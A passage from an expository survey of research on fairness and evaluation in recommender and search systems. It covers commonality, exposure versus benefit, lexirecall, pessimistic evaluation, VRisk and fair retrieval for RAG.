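The joint measures average over people, so one listener getting too much can offset another getting too little. Diaz, fellow computer scientist Andres Ferraro, and two scholars of media and communication, Gustavo Ferreira and Georgina Born, worked on a measure that rules this out. In *Measuring Commonality in Recommendation of Cultural Content* (2022), they asked whether a service makes its whole audience familiar with categories of work that recommenders tend to neglect, such as films by women or films from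 West Africa.

They first estimate how familiar each person becomes with a category:

familiarity = sum over positions i of (probability of stopping at i) × (share of the category in the top i)

The probability of stopping at position i is (1 − γ)γ^(i−1), from the same browsing model as before. The commonality of the category is then the product of everyone's familiarity:

commonality = familiarity of person 1 × familiarity of person 2 × … × familiarity of person m

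If three people each have a familiarity of 0.5, commonality is 0.125. If their familiarities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0, the average is still 0.5 but commonality is zero. The product becomes extremely small for a large audience (about 10^−1818 for 6,040 people at 0.5 each), so in practice researchers work with its logarithm.

Ferraro and colleagues compared twenty recommenders on MovieLens and found that the more accurate ones tended to have lower commonality. The rank correlation between commonality and a standard measure of ranking quality was −0.45. The most accurate recommender had very low commonality, and showing films at random gave much higher commonality. They found no evidence of a correlation between commonality and two existing fairness measures.

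Later results showed that commonality does not always conflict with accuracy. In *Commonality in Recommender Systems*, Ferraro, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) added music and books and changed how they combined categories, because one category could dominate the average. Commonality's correlation with the same quality measure was now −0.21 for films, 0.45 for music and 0.07 for books. Commonality also agreed fairly closely with an existing measure of how varied each person's list is (correlations from 0.73 to 0.85). Multiplying familiarity and averaging variety express different goals, but they often favoured the same recommenders.

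They also raised commonality directly, with a method that fills each place in a list by choosing at random between the person's usual recommendations and a list of neglected works sorted by that person's predicted taste. Drawing more often from the neglected works increased commonality and gradually reduced accuracy.

The goal comes from public service broadcasters such as the BBC, which try to give a whole population some shared culture while representing its minorities. Ferraro and colleagues want human editors to choose the categories, drawing on communities that know the music or films well. They chose the categories themselves for their experiments, so they tested the calculations but not the editorial process.

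Born and Diaz make the wider argument in *A Public Service Media Perspective on the Algorithmic Amplification of Cultural Content*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Algorithmic Amplification and Society* project, which held a symposium in April 2023. They object that personalised music services treat taste as already formed and look for music that fits it. Because these services learn from past listening, they have trouble leading people to music that earlier listeners did not reach. Born, who spent two years observing the BBC from inside, contrasts them with its pop station, Radio 1. In the late 1990s the station adopted a policy called "New Music First" to introduce listeners to artists that commercial stations would not risk playing.

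Born and Diaz also admit that commonality falls short of what they want from it. People form a public partly by knowing that others are hearing the same thing. A streaming service presents each track as a personal choice, so a million people could hear the same song without knowing that others are hearing it too. A high commonality score would not make them aware of this, though a different interface might.

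### Finding the searches that expose a document

Providers may also want to know which searches lead people to their work. Li, Li, Mitra, Diaz and Biega studied this in *Exposing Query Identification for Search Transparency* (2022). A small firm could learn whether it appears in searches customers might make, and a private person could find out which queries bring up an old page about them.

An exact answer would require running every query and checking the results, which takes a lot of computation when the collection keeps changing. Li and colleagues approximate it by using the document as the query and searching for queries that match it. This is difficult because a query can match a document well and still not expose it if many other documents match the query better.

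### Exposure and benefit

Knowing exactly how much exposure a provider gets does not show how much the provider benefits from it. Patro, Porcaro and colleagues (2022) argued in *Fair ranking* that the field had paid too little attention to the difference between exposure and benefit. If employers discriminate against Black candidates, white candidates will still get more of the jobs even when a site gives both groups equal exposure. The benefit also depends on timing. A news story needs readers today, and a restaurant needs to appear to people nearby at dinner time, so making up for lost exposure later may be worth little.

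Early exposure can also compound. An item that starts near the top collects clicks, which raise its estimated relevance and keep it there. A small seller who misses out at the beginning may go out of business before the system corrects the imbalance. Attention to one item also spreads to others through panels of similar products, and some attention comes from search engines and social media, which the platform does not control.

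Providers also adapt to a system's rules. If every listing is guaranteed exposure, a seller can get more of it by posting the same product several times. Musicians and film-makers may start producing whatever ranks well.

Errors in the data make these problems worse. Platforms often guess people's race or gender, and a fairness method that relies on wrong guesses can harm the people it is meant to help. Platforms also know less about newcomers than about established providers, so their relevance estimates may be least reliable for newcomers, who have the most to lose.

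Ekstrand and colleagues concede much of this in the monograph. They limit themselves mainly to the moment when a system answers a request, describe the software as one part of a larger social system, and give feedback loops their own chapter. But the joint exposure measures don't account for the larger social system or feedback loops. GG-F would be zero on a site that showed men and women the same mix of equally suitable jobs, even if employers then hired only the men, so equal exposure is weak evidence that there is no problem. Exposure is still worth measuring, because a vacancy that nobody sees attracts no applicants, and unequal exposure can be good evidence of a problem.

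Patro and colleagues want researchers to assess a system's effects over its whole life and to involve the people it affects. They recommend simulations in which providers adapt and early advantages build up, though the results depend on assumptions about behaviour. Improving those assumptions requires better data, including when each recommendation appeared, what the page looked like and what else it promoted. Platforms hold most of this data and have little reason to share it.

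Patro and colleagues argue for regulation. Under European guidelines on trustworthy AI, companies should test that a system works as intended throughout its life, but a company could define "intended" too narrowly to include long-term effects on providers. European guidelines on ranking let platforms withhold details that would help people manipulate the results. The researchers point to growing support for independent auditors, including in the proposed US Algorithmic Accountability Act, and ask lawmakers to settle who gets access to data, when, and in how much detail.

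Privacy law complicates this, because the European rule that companies should collect no more data than they need may stop them from recording race or gender. Patro and colleagues cite a 2020 study of that rule, which Diaz co-wrote. The study found that recommenders might work almost as well on average with less data, but that recommendations could worsen more for some users than for others.

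## Worst-served users and AI-generated answers, 2023–2026

From 2023, Diaz and several co-authors worked on ways to judge a system by the people it serves worst. An average score can barely change while some people's results get much worse, because other people's gains offset the losses. Suppose one search engine scores 1 for one person and 0 for two others, while a second engine scores 0.3 for all three. The first has the higher average, 0.33 against 0.30, although it fails two of the three people. Frequent searches also count for more than rare ones in an average, as in the Bing audit's example of retirement queries.

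### The last relevant item

Diaz, Ekstrand and Mitra started with recall, the share of all relevant items that a system finds. About a third of full papers at the main conference on recommender systems report it, but critics have long objected that most people don't need every relevant item. *Recall, Robustness, and Lexicographic Evaluation* (2023) defends recall on the grounds that when a judge marks an item as relevant, this means only that the item could satisfy somebody who made that request. One person who searches for "salsa" wants a recipe and another wants dance lessons. A researcher may already have read the best-known papers on a topic and need an obscure one.

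Diaz and his coauthors treat every non-empty combination of relevant items as what some possible user wants. With m relevant items there are 2^m − 1 such users, so three items give seven. For a broad class of ranking measures, they prove that the worst-off user is the one who wants only the lowest-ranked relevant item. Moving that item up is therefore the way to help both this user and someone who needs every relevant item. It also helps the item's provider, who is the worst-off provider.

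The political philosopher John Rawls argued that people who did not know what position they would hold in a society would choose the arrangement that was best for whoever ended up worst off. Applying this rule directly to rankings produces many ties, because most systems return only part of a collection and the method places any relevant item they miss at the very bottom. Diaz and colleagues break the ties with *leximin*, a rule from the economist Amartya Sen, which compares the second worst-off people when the worst-off are level, then the third, and so on. Their version, lexirecall, compares the positions of the last relevant items in two rankings, works upwards until it finds a difference, and prefers the ranking whose item comes sooner.

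In this example, one ranking places three relevant items at positions 1, 2 and 10, and another places the same items, in the same order, at positions 4, 5 and 9. The table shows where each of the seven possible users first finds an item they want.

| What the user wants | Number of possible users | First ranking | Second ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first item, alone or with others | 4 | 1 | 4 |
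| The second item but not the first | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Only the third item | 1 | 10 | 9 |

Under lexirecall, the second ranking is better because 9 comes before 10. Reciprocal rank, which divides 1 by the position of the first relevant item, gives the first ranking 1 and the second 0.25. Six of the seven users would each do three places better with the first ranking, and the seventh would do one place better with the second. Choosing the second ranking may be sensible for a lawyer who must not miss a document, but it is strange for someone looking for a restaurant.

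The team tested lexirecall on 21 TREC test collections and on recommendations of films, books, beer and Amazon products. They compared it with two existing recall measures: the share of relevant items in the top 1,000, and R-precision, which covers only as many positions as there are relevant items. Both produce many ties. With 10 relevant items in a collection of a million, two random rankings tie 98% of the time on the first measure and nearly always on the second, but almost never under lexirecall. Real systems tie less often because they put more relevant items near the top, but lexirecall still separated more of them. It agreed most often with the top-1,000 measure about which system was better, so it seems to capture much of what researchers already mean by recall.

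For systems that returned more than 1,000 items, lexirecall also detected more statistically significant differences than the existing recall measures. This advantage faded with shorter lists. When the team deleted some relevance labels, ties increased less under lexirecall than under the older measures. On the recommendation data, however, deleting labels changed the older measures' results about as little as lexirecall's, or less. The team think this may be a side effect of the older measures' many ties.

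These tests show that lexirecall distinguishes well between systems, but they cannot show that it identifies the people a real system serves worst. Diaz and colleagues acknowledge that behavioural data and user studies cannot validate a measure based on possible users, many of them rare, and they rely on the ethical argument instead. The method also needs nearly complete labels, because the calculation leaves out anyone who wanted a relevant item that the judges overlooked.

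Diaz's work from this period adds a new argument for stochastic ranking, because it also helps the worst-off user. If exposure is 1 divided by position and three relevant items fill the top three positions, the last of them gets 0.33 in a fixed list, but each gets 0.61 on average when the system shuffles them.

### How far to favour the worst case

In *Pessimistic Evaluation*, Diaz (2024) applied the same reasoning to a whole population of searches. Diaz argues that averaging is a moral choice because it lets a larger total gain to others offset any loss to one person. This may suit a company whose revenue depends on overall satisfaction, but it fits less well with librarianship, where codes of ethics often include equal access.

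Ranking systems by leximin instead of by average can change which one wins. On a 2004 TREC test, the two rankings of 110 systems had a rank correlation of only 0.47. In the TREC comparisons, one system dropped from 6th place to 36th and another rose from 31st to 9th. For book recommendations the correlation was 0.91, so leximin would have changed little there. Leximin was also more practical than comparing systems only by their worst search, which left 83% of the entries tied in one 2021 TREC task.

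But leximin does not account for how much people gain or lose. A change counts as an improvement even if it makes the worst-served search only slightly better and every other search much worse, as long as none drops below the old minimum. The worst search may also be one that no system could answer well. Diaz proposes pessimistic evaluation as a supplement to averages and suggests a softer version that compares small groups of the worst results instead of single ones. As the groups get larger, the result approaches that of comparing ordinary averages.

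Takehi, Diaz and Sakai (2025) raise the objection about proportion themselves in *Diversification as Risk Minimization*. A system that must do its best for the worst-served meaning of a query would have to put that meaning first even if only 0.0001% of users had it in mind. Their alternative looks at a chosen fraction of users. Suppose 51% of people who search for "jaguar" want the car, 49% want the animal, and there is room for two pages. Two car pages have an average relevance of 0.51, while one page on each has 0.50, so maximising average relevance leaves out the animal. Many diversity measures score the list for each meaning and then weight the scores by how common the meanings are. Takehi and colleagues show that this makes no difference when the score is average relevance, because it adds the same numbers in a different order.

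Their measure, VRisk, adapts a method that investors use to estimate their average loss in the worst few per cent of outcomes. For each meaning, the loss is how much worse the system's list is than the best possible list for that meaning. VRisk averages this loss over the worst-served fraction of users, β. In the jaguar example with β = 0.1, a list of two car pages has a VRisk of 1, because everyone in the worst-served tenth wanted the animal and got nothing. Replacing one car page with a page about the animal lowers VRisk to 0.5 and average relevance by 0.01. VRisk equals the average loss over all users when β is 1 and approaches the worst case as β nears zero.

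A companion method, VRisker, builds a list from the top by repeatedly adding the document that lowers VRisk most, using average relevance to break ties. When the score is average relevance, VRisker always achieves at least 63% of the largest possible reduction in risk, and in the experiments it came close to the full reduction. The team tested it on 95 Japanese queries, 50 TREC queries and film ratings from 42,902 people, treating genres like the different meanings of a query. It usually lowered risk by 20–30% compared with sorting by relevance. Its best result was on 25-result lists for the Japanese queries, where it cut risk by 33% and average relevance by only 2%. Existing diversification methods often had no lower risk than sorting by relevance.

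The TREC data did not include how common each meaning was, so Takehi and colleagues treated the meanings as equally likely. With about six meanings per query, each accounts for roughly 17% of users, so the worst-served tenth all have the same meaning in mind. For a typical query in that set, VRisk at its default setting is therefore the same as the pure worst case it was supposed to improve on. A real search engine would have to estimate these probabilities. When the team added random errors to them, VRisker still had the lowest risk of the methods they compared.

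### Biased relevance judgments

All these methods assume that the relevance labels are accurate, but people's judgments of an item may depend on the group it is associated with. In *The Impact of Group Membership Bias on the Quality and Fairness* (2023), Vardasbi, de Rijke and colleagues, including Diaz, consider employers who click less often on equally good candidates from one group. A job site that learns from those clicks underestimates the group's merit. If it then distributes exposure by estimated merit, it repeats the employers' bias while appearing fair.

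The team simulated this with entrance-exam scores from the Indian Institutes of Technology. When they lowered one gender's apparent scores by about 40%, that group's target exposure relative to the other's fell to 60% of the correct value. Their correction brought it back to 90%. The method pools many searches and finds the adjustment that makes the two groups' scores most alike, which assumes that the groups are equally good overall. When the scores were lowered by only 20%, the method estimated a 27% reduction, probably because it counted some of the real difference in exam scores as bias.

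### Fair retrieval for AI-generated answers

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds documents and a language model writes an answer from them. The model often receives only the first few. If four shoe companies have equally relevant pages and the system always gives the model the same two, the other companies will probably never appear in the answer. In *Towards Fair RAG*, Kim and Diaz (2025) tested whether choosing documents by random draw could give relevant pages a more equal chance of reaching the model without making the answers worse.

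They used the score-based randomisation from the 2020 work on expected exposure. They rescaled each document's retrieval score to a value s between 1 and 2 and made its chance of being drawn next proportional to e^(s^α), so a higher α means less randomness. At α = 1, the highest-scoring document is 2.7 times as likely to come first as the lowest-scoring one. At α = 2 it is 20 times as likely, and at α = 8 the order hardly changes. For each query they drew 100 rankings and passed the first five documents from each to the language model.

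They also replaced human judgments of relevance with a test of usefulness. They gave the model each document on its own and compared its answer with the one it wrote without any documents. A document counted as useful if the answer scored higher with it, so the same document can be useful to one model but not to another.

The experiments combined three retrieval methods with four of Google's Flan language models, which are far weaker than the models of 2026. The seven tasks came from LaMP, a benchmark for personalised writing and prediction, and included writing news headlines and choosing which paper an author would cite. LaMP's documents come from one user's own history, so the experiments did not test how rival companies compete for a place in an answer.

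Near-uniform draws lowered all twelve combinations' scores on headlines. With mild randomisation, all twelve scored at least as high on headlines as they did with a fixed ranking, and eight did so on citations. Only three of these 24 differences were statistically significant, and all three were improvements. The results are good evidence that a little randomness does little harm, but weaker evidence that it improves answers.

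Kim and Diaz used another model to judge whether each document supported an answer, to find out which ones contributed to it. Fairer retrieval generally spread this attribution more evenly, but the answers drew on fewer of the five documents, apparently because the random draws brought in less useful ones.

Exposure to a model is an even less reliable sign that a provider benefits than exposure in ordinary search, because the person asking may never see the document. A journalist gains if the answer credits the article, sends readers to it or leads to payment, but may lose if the answer replaces a visit. Kim and Diaz therefore measure attribution separately from retrieval. They also warn that if companies paid for every document a model received, random selection could reward providers of irrelevant documents.

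A separate team has since studied fairness in the content of the answers. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave models questions with two equally acceptable answers, such as a man and a woman who both fit a description, and measured how often the models chose each group. They varied the mix of documents at each position and estimated how strongly each position affected the answer. Their method, FARO, uses these estimates to choose relevant documents that should keep the answers balanced. It substantially reduced bias in most settings across four open models, and the estimates predicted bias well in 17 of 24 tests.

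FARO could produce balanced answers while drawing on the same few sources every time. Kim and Diaz's method could share exposure widely and still produce answers that favour men. Zhao and colleagues also found that a document's influence depends on its position, and that documents in some positions push the answer the opposite way. This casts doubt on Kim and Diaz's simplifying assumption that a model attends equally to all five documents. FARO's developers point out that their measure finds no bias in a model that refuses every question.

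### One metric for many communities

As a system reaches more people, they are more likely to disagree about what a good answer is. *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* (Diaz and Madaio, 2023) uses this to challenge a common reading of AI scaling laws, which describe how a model's score improves as developers add data, computing power or parameters. The score depends on whose data the developers use for testing, and a larger dataset usually includes more communities, some of which may want a different test. Western measures of fairness, for example, can miss caste discrimination in India, and different groups disagree about which comments are hateful. The more communities a system affects, the greater the risk that a single metric inaccurately measures its quality for some of them.

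Diaz and Madaio support their claim with earlier research rather than an experiment of their own. They cite 2021 studies in which larger models were less truthful on one test and more likely to produce toxic text, and a 2024 study in which models trained on a larger image dataset more often labelled Black people's faces as criminals. These studies show that scale can make particular outcomes worse, but each used a fixed metric, so they do not test the claim about communities with conflicting metrics. The 2021 models were also much weaker than those of 2026.

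The best reply to Diaz and Madaio is that a scaling law only predicts a score on a stated test, usually how well a model predicts the next word, and a more varied audience does not make that prediction wrong. Disagreement between communities also does not mean that anyone's results get worse, since a larger model could improve by every community's own standard, even if some gain more than others. Their opening example partly supports this reply. Adding languages to a model can make it worse at all of them, but this is because the languages compete for limited capacity, and a larger model has more capacity.

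Their argument is stronger against the further claim that a better score means a better system for everybody, but even there they say only that models "may not" keep improving for all communities. A later survey, *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law* (2025), overstates their position by saying they believe scaling laws fail in diverse real-world applications.

Diaz and Madaio propose letting communities choose their own measures and plotting a separate scaling curve for each measure. This would test the claim directly. They also suggest applying Rawls's rule by judging a model on how well it serves the community it serves worst, according to that community's own values, but they warn that some communities' values are toxic. The rule provides no way to decide whose standards should count.

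*Rigor in AI* (2025), a position paper by Olteanu, Diaz and others, argues more broadly that rigour takes more than correct methods. Researchers should also define what they are measuring, state the values behind their choices and draw only conclusions the evidence supports. By that standard, a flawless scaling curve supports a claim about the metric it plots, but a claim that a particular community benefits needs evidence from that community.
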